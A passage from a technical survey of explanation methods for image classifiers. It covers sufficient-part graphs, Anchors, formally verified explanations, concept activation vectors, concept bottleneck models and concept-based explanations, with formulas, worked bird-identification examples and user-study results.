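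The number of separate explanations per image is less certain, because two tables in the paper disagree. For sets that share at most one patch, found with the widest search, one table gives an average of 4.51 sets per image and a most common count of three. In the other, 59% of images have exactly one set, which would make one the most common count, and 31% have between two and five. Even if all the remaining images had 15 sets, the most that this search returns, the average would be only about three. The tables also disagree about sets that share no patches. One gives two as the most common count, but in the other, 79% of images have one set.

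Li's (2021) retrospective on the team's work, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, reports that about 30% of images have more than one explanation. This fits the table of percentages, so the paper's summary figure of about five explanations per image is probably wrong. The retrospective also says the search covered 5,000 images, while the paper says 50,000. The number of explanations depends on how much overlap the researchers allow. Model 2's two sets would count as one explanation under the stricter limit, because both contain C.

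Graphs take longer to make than saliency maps. On a data-centre graphics processor, finding and drawing a graph took an average of 20 seconds with the narrowest search and 38 seconds with the widest, while Grad-CAM took under four seconds.

### Whether people can use the graphs

Shitole and colleagues tested structured attention graphs on 60 engineering students at their university, randomly assigning each student to see the graphs, I-GOS maps or Grad-CAM maps. Each of ten questions showed a photograph with the network's label and two copies with different parts hidden. Participants chose which copy the network was more likely to give the same label and rated their confidence. They answered first without an explanation and then again with one.

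Participants who used the graphs got 8.6 of the ten questions right on average, compared with 5.4 for those who used I-GOS maps and 5.3 for those who used Grad-CAM maps. Guessing would give five. The graphs' advantage over each kind of map was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The graphs also helped people recognise when they might be wrong. Graph users were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while map users were about equally confident in both.

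The task suits the graph closely, because the questions were about the network's confidence in partly hidden images, which is what the graph's nodes display. The partly hidden copies in the questions did not appear in the graph, but clicking on a copy highlighted the nodes that shared patches with it. Li also writes that the study concentrated on images with several explanations, which are a minority by the team's own count. A saliency map should also help with the study's questions if it colours the parts that matter, but its users did hardly better than chance. The results come from only ten photographs and a group of young engineers, and the study didn't test whether the graph helps anyone notice a wrong label.

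To find out which part of the design helped, the researchers recruited 40 more students and removed one of the design's two components for each new group. One group saw the graph without highlighting, and the other saw only the three roots, with highlighting. Both scored significantly lower than users of the full version. Users of the graph without highlighting still scored higher than users of either kind of map, and the roots alone took less time to read.

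Li reports that highlighting raised accuracy with the graph from 66% to 86% and cut response times by 30%. In an earlier version, participants spent much of their time matching the patches in the question to those in the graph. They took 140% longer than people with no explanation and did no better. Even with the final version, participants took 70% longer than with a heatmap. A developer who copies the graph without the interactive highlighting would therefore lose much of the benefit.

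### Rules with precision and coverage

A structured attention graph applies to one photograph, and a user can't tell from it how the network would treat another. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addresses this with if-then rules. An anchor is a rule that holds for the given input and nearly guarantees the model's output on similar inputs. Anchors work for text and tables as well as images.

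Software first makes many variants of the input by changing parts of it at random. The precision of a rule is the share of variants satisfying it that get the same output as the original. Its coverage is the share of all variants that satisfy it. If $x$ is the original input, $z$ a variant drawn from the distribution $D$, and $A(z)$ equals 1 when the rule $A$ holds for $z$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z) = 1\big), \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\big(A(z) = 1\big)$$

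Suppose a model rates the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, and software produces 1,000 variants by replacing words with others of the same part of speech. The counts below are invented.

| Words the rule requires | Variants that contain them | Rated positive | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 500 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| not | 500 | 300 | 60% | 50% |
| not, bad | 250 | 245 | 98% | 25% |
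| not, bad, movie | 125 | 124 | 99.2% | 12.5% |

Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 95%. Neither "not" nor "bad" reaches that alone, but the two together do. Adding "movie" would raise the precision slightly and halve the coverage, so the method selects the rule "not, bad". A LIME explanation of this sentence might give "not" a positive weight, and a reader could wrongly apply that to "This movie is not good". The anchor prevents this mistake because it applies only to sentences that contain both of its words.

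The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. It draws extra variants when two candidates are hard to tell apart, and accepts a rule only if its precision is high enough with 95% confidence. Among the accepted rules, it returns the one with the highest coverage. The search took between a few seconds and a few minutes in the 2018 experiments.

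Some of the rules revealed serious faults. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be re-arrested, one anchor for "re-arrested" included being male and being black. For a model that answers questions about a picture, the word "What" was enough to produce the answer "dog", even in the variant "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?". Nobody would ask that question, so the rule may overstate how often the model goes wrong in practice, but it shows how little of the question the model used.

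A study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course compared anchors with LIME. Participants saw explanations of individual outputs and then predicted the model's output on new cases, choosing "I don't know" unless they were very confident. The table gives the results after one explanation. Each cell shows the percentage of predictions that were right, followed by the percentage of cases in which participants made a prediction.

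| Model's task | No explanation | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether income is above $50,000 | 54.8 / 79.6 | 68.3 / 89.2 | 100.0 / 43.1 |
| Predict re-arrest | 83.1 / 63.5 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 97.8 / 24.6 |
| Answer questions about picture 1 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 93.0 / 31.9 |
| Answer questions about picture 2 | 68.4 / 30.8 | 76.3 / 54.2 | 98.9 / 27.3 |

Participants with anchors were rarely wrong, but they made far fewer predictions than those with LIME. On re-arrest, after one explanation, those with LIME were just as accurate and predicted more than twice as many cases. After a second explanation, accuracy on re-arrest was 95.8% with anchors and 72.9% with LIME, while accuracy on income was 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME. Anchors were quicker to use in every task, and 21 of the 26 participants preferred them. The results favour anchors where a confident mistake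 is worse than an "I don't know", but they are weaker evidence that anchors help people understand more of the model.

One anchor usually covers few cases. In simulations on the re-arrest data, the average anchor for a model made of 400 decision trees applied to 4.8% of new cases. Ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half of the new cases, so a set of rules can come close to a global explanation.

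Anchors become unwieldy when the model's prediction is uncertain. For a man with a predicted 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, the rule needed nine of his 12 recorded characteristics and would apply to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend LIME for such cases, but warn that users may still generalise too far. Two anchors with opposite outputs can also apply to the same new case, although their high precision makes this unlikely. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, adds that anchors require software to cut continuous values such as age into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

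### Sufficiency with a guarantee

A rule with 98% precision has exceptions, and sampling may miss the important ones. Logic-based explanations, also called abductive explanations, rule out every exception within a stated range of inputs. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) is an early work on the approach. A set $S$ of features is sufficient in this sense if

$$f(x') = f(x) \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in S \ \text{ and } \ |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \notin S$$

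Here $f$ returns the label. The features in $S$ keep their values, and the others may each change by up to $\varepsilon$, in any combination. The original version allowed the other features to take any value, but neural network researchers usually restrict them to small changes.

The standard way to find a minimal set is to start with all the features fixed and try releasing them one by one. After each release, a verifier, which is a program that proves properties of a network, checks whether the label could change. If it could, the feature goes back into the set. For Model 1, releasing a patch means allowing it to be visible or covered. Releasing A and then B leaves C, and releasing C too would allow the label to become no, so the result is {C}. Releasing C first gives {A, B}. Both sets are correct and minimal, and which one the user sees depends only on the order of release.

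Verifiers often work with ranges. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network that has three inputs and two classes. When two of the inputs are fixed, one class's score stays between 46 and 55 and the other's stays between 15 and 22. These ranges don't overlap, so no permitted value of the third input can change the label.

The procedure takes a lot of computation because it needs a check for every feature, and exact checks are NP-complete problems, which no known method can solve quickly as they grow. Bassan and colleagues speed up the checks by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network. The smaller network outputs ranges guaranteed to contain the original scores, so any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, the software tests the counterexample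 on the original network. If the label doesn't change there, the software splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, the average fell from six and a half hours to just under three. With the search on MNIST limited to 100 seconds, the method narrowed the explanation to 204 of 784 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard procedure.

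Bassan and colleagues also checked the sets that Anchors returns. Only 25% were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on the traffic signs and 3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. However, Anchors took about a second or less per image, and it doesn't guarantee that its sets have no exceptions. Given these low rates, users shouldn't treat an anchor as proof that a set is sufficient.

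#### Scaling to larger networks

Releasing many features at once would save time, but features that are each safe to release alone may not be safe to release together. In Model 1, covering A alone or C alone leaves the output at yes, but covering both turns it to no. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by calculating an upper limit on the combined effect of a group. The correct class is guaranteed to beat each competing class by some minimum margin, and each released pixel uses up part of every margin. The software releases the pixels that use up the least until a margin runs out, then recalculates the limits for the remaining pixels.

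On a convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME took 7.4 seconds to find sets of 322 features on average, while VeriX+, the method from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), took 185 seconds and found sets of 338. FAME's sets were larger than VeriX+'s on one of the four networks. FAME uses conservative bounds, so its sets are always sufficient but may include pixels that an exact check would show to be unnecessary.

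Boumazouza and colleagues then tried a small residual network (a design with connections that skip layers) on CIFAR-10. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main procedure took about 32 minutes per image and released an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels from the explanation. The paper gives a lower average, 241, for the full procedure, although its extra step can only release more pixels, possibly because the two averages cover different images. In both cases, more than half of the picture remained in the explanation on average, so a user would learn little about what the network responded to.

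The guarantee is also narrower than the word "sufficient" suggests. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the released pixels could change by at most 2 steps on a brightness scale of 255, which most people would not notice. The label provably stays the same under any such change, but it might differ if the same pixels were black. The explanation can help an engineer find where a network is vulnerable to tiny alterations, but a birdwatcher who asks which parts of the bird were enough to identify it needs a different test.

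| | Structured attention graph | Anchors | Verified explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the other parts | Software blacks them out | Random replacements | Every permitted small change |
| What the result establishes | At least 90% of the original confidence in that one test | The same output for at least 95% of variants, with high probability | The same label without exception |
| Time per explanation | About 20 to 38 seconds | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to hours, on small networks |

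Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that earlier formal methods consider whichever competing label is nearest, even if confusing the two would be harmless. Their method, ViTaX, tests the model's resilience against one alternative that the user names, much like asking "why not a Marsh Wren?" Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, look for minimal sufficient sets of concepts instead of pixels and display them as heatmaps, which resemble saliency maps but come with a guarantee of sufficiency. For inputs that vary in size, such as text strings and molecular graphs, *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that there may be no method that always finds a sufficient part, depending on the classifier and on which pieces the method may select.

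### Where sufficient parts mislead

Covering parts of an image creates a picture unlike anything in the training data, and a network may respond to the sharp edges of a black patch. Shitole and colleagues softened the corners of their patches, and more images had a small sufficient set when they replaced the black areas with a heavily blurred version of the photograph. But Li warns that the network can still recognise the object in some blurred images, so the "hidden" part still contributes. The team therefore checks that confidence in the label is close to zero when the whole image is blurred. A developer can also run the search with both kinds of mask and distrust any set that appears with only one.

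Finer grids make this problem worse, because a search with thousands of small patches can find odd patterns that change the output but don't show how the network treats ordinary photographs. But a coarse grid can miss small details. Li describes a network that classified chest X-rays for COVID-19. A detailed heatmap showed that the network sometimes responded to a printed character in the corner of the image, while a coarse Grad-CAM map highlighted only the chest. The team confirmed the fault with a test of sufficiency, in which the network still labeled an image COVID-19 when the chest was blurred and the character remained. The heatmap and the test worked well together here, since the heatmap located the suspicious character and the test showed that it was enough to produce the label.

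Structured attention graphs also assume that revealing more of an image never lowers confidence. Shitole and colleagues call this reasonable, but it can fail. Suppose Model 3 outputs yes if C is visible, except when D is visible and E isn't. On the full image the output is yes. A search that tests a set of patches by blacking out everything else would return {C}, and a user would conclude that C always suffices. But if only E is covered, C and D stay visible and the output is no. A logic-based method that considers every way of covering the other patches would return {C, E}, which does guarantee a yes. The assumption could easily fail in real photographs, where a feature of a second bird might lower the confidence in the first.

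Finally, there may be too many valid explanations to show. A model that outputs yes whenever any 25 of 49 patches are visible has about 63 trillion minimal sufficient sets. Shitole and colleagues note that no method can learn every rule of this general type from a practical number of yes-or-no tests. Their graph shows three sets, chosen for variety, which is a sensible limit for readers. But a user who covers a patch from each of the three may expect the label to change and find that a fourth, omitted set preserves it. An interface should therefore label the list as incomplete and let the user cover any part of the picture and rerun the network.

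## Explaining a decision by named concepts and their relations

A set of sufficient parts can show that a bird's head is enough for the label "House Wren", but not what the network detected there. Concepts can describe what it detected. A concept is a property that people can name, such as "red head" or "white eyebrow stripe", and that is linked to something the model computes. Explanations made of concepts can also state relations, such as a ladder being above the wheels.

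A developer has to decide where the concepts come from. If people supply them, the explanation uses familiar words but covers only the concepts somebody thought to test. If software extracts them from the network, they may include something nobody expected, but somebody has to work out what they are. Li, whose team at Oregon State University chose extraction, argues that people and networks may not reason alike, so human concepts could mislead. He adds that a network might have learned something people have no concept for yet, as happened in Go and chess.

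### Testing a concept that a person supplies

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To define a concept such as "striped", the user could collect photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs for contrast. Software runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer, which are the numbers its neurons output for each picture. It then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

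Write $f(x)$ for the layer's activations on image $x$ and $h_k$ for the function that turns them into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of that score to concept $C$, and the TCAV score for the whole class, are

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v_C, \qquad \mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\text{number of class-}k\text{ images with } S_{C,k}(x) > 0}{\text{number of class-}k\text{ images}}$$

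The sensitivity is a gradient, like the simplest saliency map, but it measures the effect of a small step towards "striped" instead of a small change to one pixel. Suppose the layer has two neurons and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradients for three zebra photographs are (2, 1), (1, −0.5) and (−2, 1), the sensitivities are 2.0, 0.2 and −0.4. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.67. Sensitivities of 2.0 and 0.2 count equally, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that stripes account for 90% of the decision.

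A set of random pictures also yields a vector, and its score could be high by accident. TCAV therefore repeats the fit, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keeps a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of an ImageNet classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

The concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also included "female" for aprons, which suggests a bias that no single photograph would reveal. TCAV is a global method because each score describes a whole class, and it doesn't require retraining the network. For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested.

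A concept's name may still not match its vector. When the experimenters sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" concept, pinstripes came first. The vector captures whatever distinguishes the example photographs from the random ones, and for chief executives that apparently includes suits. Sorting pictures this way is an easy check to make before trusting the name. One remedy is to contrast related concepts directly, for instance by fitting "striped" against dotted and meshed textures instead of random pictures.

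The experiment in which saliency maps barely helped online workers also tested TCAV. Four networks learned to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers from photographs with captions, which were wrong more often for some networks than for others. The experimenters then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture. TCAV scores closely matched this ground truth. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, the picture mattered more when the captions were less reliable. The workers never saw the TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have interpreted them correctly.

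In a medical test, the model graded retinal damage from diabetes on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight, but TCAV provides no way to do that.

### Correcting a concept by hand

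A concept bottleneck model gives the user a way to intervene. It is a classifier in two stages, and Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The first stage, $g$, estimates a list of named concepts from the image. The second, $h$, predicts the label from that list alone. Training penalises errors in both:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat c), \qquad \text{loss} = L_Y\big(h(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big)$$

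Here $y$ is the true label, $c_j$ is the true value of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count compared with the label.

The app that labelled the Marsh Wren "House Wren" might calculate the lead of Marsh Wren over House Wren in its second stage as 4 × (eyebrow stripe) − 2. If the first stage gives the stripe a value of 0.2, the lead is −1.2 and the label is "House Wren". A birdwatcher who can see the stripe can change the value to 1, which raises the lead to 2 and changes the label to "Marsh Wren". The same edit also shows what the label would have been if the first stage had detected the stripe.

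Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays and bird photographs. Accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks and improved significantly when people corrected the concepts. The method requires training images labeled for every concept and a network built this way from the start. Correction also requires a user who can judge the concepts better than the model, and novice birdwatchers usually can't.

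#### When a concept carries extra information

The bottleneck is supposed to guarantee that the label depends only on the named concepts, but the concept values can carry other information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose both wrens have brown wings. The first stage could output 0.90 for "brown wings" on House Wrens and 0.96 on Marsh Wrens, and the second stage could learn to separate the species at 0.93. The user would read "brown wings: yes" both times and wouldn't know that this value decided the label. If she then confirmed a House Wren's brown wings by setting the value to 1, the label would change to "Marsh Wren", even though the bird does have brown wings.

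Developers can round the values to yes or no before the second stage, or train that stage on the true concepts so that its training data doesn't contain the hidden code. Either remedy can reduce accuracy when there are too few named concepts to tell the classes apart, because leakage was making up for the missing ones. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, report that the natural remedies do not fully prevent leakage. An auditor can still look for it by rounding the values and checking whether the labels change.

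### Extracting concepts from the network

The Oregon State team's explanation network, XNN, needs no concept labels. In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) attached this small network to a late layer of a bird classifier without changing the classifier. For each species, XNN compresses the layer's 4,096 numbers into five features, and a weighted sum of the five reproduces the classifier's score for that species.

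Training balances three losses:

- The faithfulness loss penalises any difference between the weighted sum and the classifier's score. On its own, it would allow a useless solution in which one feature simply copies the score.
- The sparse reconstruction loss requires the five features to recover some of the original 4,096 numbers. It tolerates large errors on the rest, since recovering all of them would bring in information that has nothing to do with the species.
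- The orthogonality loss penalises features that rise and fall together across the training images, so that the five don't all represent the same thing.

A heatmap then shows where each feature responds, with the feature's contribution to the score printed above. For one European goldfinch, a feature on the golden feathers contributed 63.1 and one on the red forehead contributed 15.2. People chose the words "golden feathers" and "red forehead" after looking at the heatmaps.

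The weighted sum imitates the classifier very closely. Replacing the classifier's score with the weighted sum left the predicted label unchanged in 99.99% of test cases across 200 bird species, and in 94.79% for photographs of ten kinds of room. Qi and colleagues also compared the five heatmaps with a single heatmap from the same method. They removed everything that the maps did not highlight, filled the gaps with an inpainting program, and ran the classifier again. For 30 species, accuracy was 88.0% on the original photographs, 84.3% with the areas from the five maps, and 67.4% with the area from the single map. Five maps may cover more of the bird than one, so this result doesn't prove that separating the concepts caused the higher accuracy.

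The features are also less specific than the goldfinch example suggests. By a measure of spread, each one covered the equivalent of about seven of the 15 bird parts marked in the dataset, while a single heatmap covered about 13. Li points out that six of the 15 parts are close together on the head, so a blurred map easily spills from one to another. He also writes that the team later found the heatmap method unreliable because it tends to highlight strong edges, which makes the concepts displayed with it less trustworthy.

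Brown University's *New tool explains how AI ‘sees’ images* (2023) presents CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization), a more recent method that also extracts concepts. The university developed it with an institute in Toulouse to interpret how a network has learned to represent objects.

#### Gulls, cancer cells and woodpeckers

The team asked non-experts to tell apart five kinds of gull that look very similar. Their accuracy rose from 56% to 72% when they saw XNN's explanations. In a second task, with four categories of breast cancer cells, the explanations did not improve accuracy. The team had expected the cells to be hard for non-experts, but after a brief learning period the participants were almost as accurate as the network, so the explanations had little room to help.

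Li concludes that such explanations can help people with a task only if they find it difficult. Both studies measured how well people classified images, not how well they understood the network. A person could learn to recognise gulls from a good set of pictures and still have no idea when the classifier will fail. Many of the Merlin users, however, wanted to be taught to recognise birds. For people who want to judge the network, Li suggests showing them several networks of different quality and asking them to predict what each will do.

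XNN can also merge two visual features into one. Only male downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head. One of XNN's features focused on the spot in males and on a different area in females, so it amounted to "red spot or something else". The losses don't prevent this. If three pictures of a species contain property A and three others contain property B, one feature that responds to either will predict the species perfectly, and since no second feature is needed, there is none for it to overlap with. A user who saw only males would name the feature "red spot" and be wrong about the females.

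Li says this problem is common and may be fundamental, because networks compress what they learn and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A loss that enforced "one thing per feature" would need a measure of what people regard as one thing. Nobody has a good automatic measure of this, so the team asked people.

### Letting users name what the network uses

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) had five annotators sort XNN's heatmaps for 12 bird species. For each photograph, software selected the fewest features that supplied 90% of the evidence for the species, usually two or three. The annotators saw all the heatmaps for a species at once, without knowing which feature each came from. They grouped maps that seemed to show the same thing, named each group, and left the rest unnamed.

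The names then made it possible to summarise a whole test set. According to one annotator's names, 57% of the explanations for the Laysan albatross consisted of "eye" and "close wing" together. For the black-capped vireo, which the classifier identified with 96% accuracy, 88% consisted of "eye" alone. A developer could reasonably ask whether the classifier would recognise a vireo whose face is hidden. The summary doesn't show what about the eye mattered, though, and it may have been the conspicuous white rings around this bird's eyes.

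For most species, annotators left between 20% and 40% of the heatmaps unnamed. Some highlighted the edge of the photograph or a patch of background, and others had too few similar maps to form a group. Most annotators named every important feature in fewer than half of the photographs, though they could usually name at least one. Unnamed maps are worth keeping in the interface, because a classifier that responds to the edge of a photograph may have a fault.

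Naming also showed that one computed feature often covered several things that people consider different. For the common tern, only 37% of the named maps matched the most common name for their feature, compared with 77% for the red-winged blackbird. The groups that people made are therefore a better basis for an explanation than the raw features.

For most maps, either all five annotators gave a name or none did. They also grouped the maps similarly. When each of one annotator's groups could be paired with only one of another's, an average of 69% of the maps that both had named fell into paired groups for the mallard, and 96% for the blackbird. The names they chose were much less consistent. What one person called "Eye" another called "Head and Wing", and Hamidi-Haines and colleagues warn against trusting the labels. An interface should show a few example pictures beside each name so that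 readers can see what the annotator meant. In *User‐guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (2021), the team reported a further study with two recognition tasks, in which participants again needed only a few concepts and agreed significantly on them.

Agreement among people doesn't prove that a name describes what a network's feature responds to. Five annotators can all write "eye" for a feature that responds to the white ring around the eye. Researchers can test the name by changing the picture, for instance by painting over the ring but not the eye, and checking whether the feature's value drops.

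### Stating how the parts relate

A list of concepts does not show how they are arranged. *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, by Ge, Xiao and colleagues, presents a four-step method that represents an image as a structural concept graph, in which nodes stand for visual parts and arrows for the relations between them. In structured attention graphs, by contrast, the nodes are copies of a photograph with parts hidden.

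1. Software cuts the images of each class into segments, groups similar segments, and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores. The top groups become that class's concepts. For a fire engine, these were the grill, bumper, wheel and ladder.
2. For a new image, it looks for segments that resemble the concepts of each possible class and builds one graph per class. Each arrow records the positions of two parts and a learned weight for how much one depends on the other.
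3. A second network, which sees only the graphs, learns to reproduce the original classifier's outputs. During training, software sometimes hides one of the concepts, so that the imitation also has to hold for incomplete images.
4. Gradients through this second network assign a positive or negative contribution to every node and arrow.

The user gets a coloured graph for each class. For a photograph of a fire engine, all four parts and their positions counted in favour of "fire engine". The graphs for "ambulance" and "school bus" were mostly negative, because the parts found in the photograph matched those vehicles poorly. To learn why the photograph was not classified as an ambulance, the user can see which part or position counted against that class, which is more direct than comparing two heatmaps.

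The contributions describe the second network, though, which can give the same outputs as the classifier for different reasons. Hiding concepts during training partly guards against this. In the first step, most of the concepts extracted from only 50 photographs of ambulances fell on the background, so Ge and colleagues now keep only the areas that Grad-CAM highlights. The graph therefore can't include any background that the classifier relies on but Grad-CAM misses.

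#### Learning a rule about relations

Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, goes further and produces a rule in words. It takes positive examples, negative examples and known facts, and searches for an if-then rule that covers the positive examples but not the negative ones. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) combined it with LIME to explain classifiers of toy-block pictures. LIME located the important parts, and a logic program called Aleph learned how they had to be arranged.

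Consider a classifier that outputs yes only when a red block lies on a blue one. Covering either block turns the output to no, so both blocks get a Shapley value of 1/2, and the only minimal sufficient set contains both. Neither explanation reveals that the order matters. The logic program also receives a picture with blue on top of red, to which the classifier outputs no. The rule "contains a red block and a blue block" covers both pictures, so the program adds a condition:

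$$\text{yes}(P) \leftarrow \text{red}(A),\ \text{blue}(B),\ \text{in}(A,P),\ \text{in}(B,P),\ \text{on}(A,B)$$

In words, the output is yes for picture $P$ if $P$ contains a red block $A$ on a blue block $B$. $A$ and $B$ can stand for any blocks, so the rule also applies to new pictures.

The program can use only relations that somebody has defined, such as "on" or "left of", and it needs reliable software to find the blocks. If the classifier actually responded to the shadow between the blocks, the search would return the closest rule it could build from the defined relations. As with anchors, developers should check how often the rule and the classifier agree on new pictures, including pictures that swap or move the parts.

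### Classifiers that decide by asking questions

Long lists of concepts are hard to read. XNN has five features for each of 200 species, or 1,000 in total, and a bottleneck with a hundred concepts shows a hundred values for every photograph. Showing only the largest few values makes the list readable but leaves out part of the basis for the decision.

*Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) avoids this trade-off with a classifier that bases each decision on only a few concepts. It chooses yes-or-no questions about the image, one at a time, from a list that people wrote, and stops when the answers settle the label. The user reads the finished chain of questions and answers but doesn't take part in it.

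The next question is the one with the highest mutual information with the label, given the answers so far. Mutual information measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. If $Y$ is the label, $q(X)$ the answer to question $q$ about image $X$, and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ the answers so far, the classifier chooses

$$q_{k+1} = \arg\max_q\, I\big(q(X);\, Y \mid a_1,\dots,a_k\big), \qquad I = H(\text{before}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{after})\big], \qquad H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

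$H$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely labels have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a known label has 0.

Suppose a bird is equally likely to be a marsh wren, a house wren, a mallard or a common tern, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A question about webbed feet splits the four labels two and two. Either answer leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question provides 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information. A question about an eyebrow stripe splits them one and three. The answer is yes with probability 1/4, which leaves no uncertainty, and no with probability 3/4, which leaves three labels and 1.585 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, so this question provides 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

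| Question | Birds with the answer "yes" | Value at the start | Value once webbed feet are ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have webbed feet? | Mallard, common tern | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Does it have a white eyebrow stripe? | Marsh Wren | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Does it have a forked tail? | Common tern | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |

The classifier's first question is whether the bird has webbed feet. If the answer is no, only the wrens remain, and the question about the stripe now provides a full bit of information. The complete explanation might be "Webbed feet? No. Eyebrow stripe? Yes. Marsh Wren." Ruling out one species at a time would take 2.25 questions on average instead of two.

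Unreliable answers change the order of the questions. If the answer about the feet were wrong 10% of the time, that question would provide only 0.53 bits of information, and it would be better to start with a reliable question about the stripe. The method also looks only one step ahead. When two answers together determine the label but neither is informative alone, both questions have a value of zero, and the classifier may select neither.

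Before every question, the 2022 version had to sample from a generative model, a program that learns how answers and labels occur together. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) trains one network to choose the questions and another to predict the label, which makes the chains much faster to produce. *Information Pursuit for Interpretable Classification of Chest Radiology Reports* (2025) applies the idea to text. It collects typical facts from a large set of reports, then checks whether a few of them follow from a new report and predicts the diagnosis from the answers.

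Because the label depends only on the answers, the chain faithfully explains the step from answers to label. But for photographs, another opaque network usually supplies the answers. If that network reports an eyebrow stripe because it detected reeds, the chain will look sensible but be wrong. The user can check the answers against the bird, which is easier for two questions than for a hundred concepts.

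### Whether concepts help people more than heatmaps

*Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019) directly compares concepts and heatmaps as explanations for models that score how similar two images are or how well two items of clothing go together. When such a model matches a gold necklace with a ring, a saliency map highlights the necklace, the only object in its picture. The paper's method, SANE, adds an attribute such as "golden". It ranks attributes by a weighted sum of three values: how likely the attribute is to be present, how closely its location matches the saliency map, and its TCAV score.

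In the user study, 59 participants each saw ten sets of three images and guessed which of two the model had rated as the better match for the third. Different groups saw different explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, followed by the percentage of participants who found the explanations helpful.

| Explanation | Fashion: correct / helpful | Animals: correct / helpful |
|---|---|---|
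| None | 66.0 / – | 42.0 / – |
| Random maps | 66.0 / 20.0 | 50.0 / 18.2 |
| Saliency maps | 56.7 / 100.0 | 53.8 / 87.5 |
| Most likely attribute | 62.5 / 66.7 | 53.1 / 69.2 |
| SANE attribute | 68.9 / 66.7 | 61.3 / 87.5 |
| Random maps and SANE attribute | 65.8 / 75.0 | 59.2 / 66.7 |
| Saliency maps and SANE attribute | 70.0 / 55.6 | 52.5 / 62.5 |

SANE's attributes beat saliency maps by 12.2 points on fashion and 7.5 on animals. They also beat an ordinary classifier's top predicted attribute, so the benefit didn't come only from seeing a word. On fashion, everyone who saw saliency maps called them helpful, yet this group did worse than people given no explanation.

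Showing the map with the attribute gave the best result on fashion, though only by 1.1 points. On animals, the pair did worse than the attribute alone and slightly worse than the map alone. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because 59 people were divided among seven versions and each question got between one and four answers. The study supports showing a relevant attribute, but it doesn't settle whether to add a map.

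Plummer and colleagues also tested whether the attributes mattered to the model. In one example, SANE's explanation for why a dress matched black leggings was that the dress was white. Changing the dress to most other colours lowered the match score, but changing it to black raised the score. A developer can run the same kind of test on any concept that is easy to edit.

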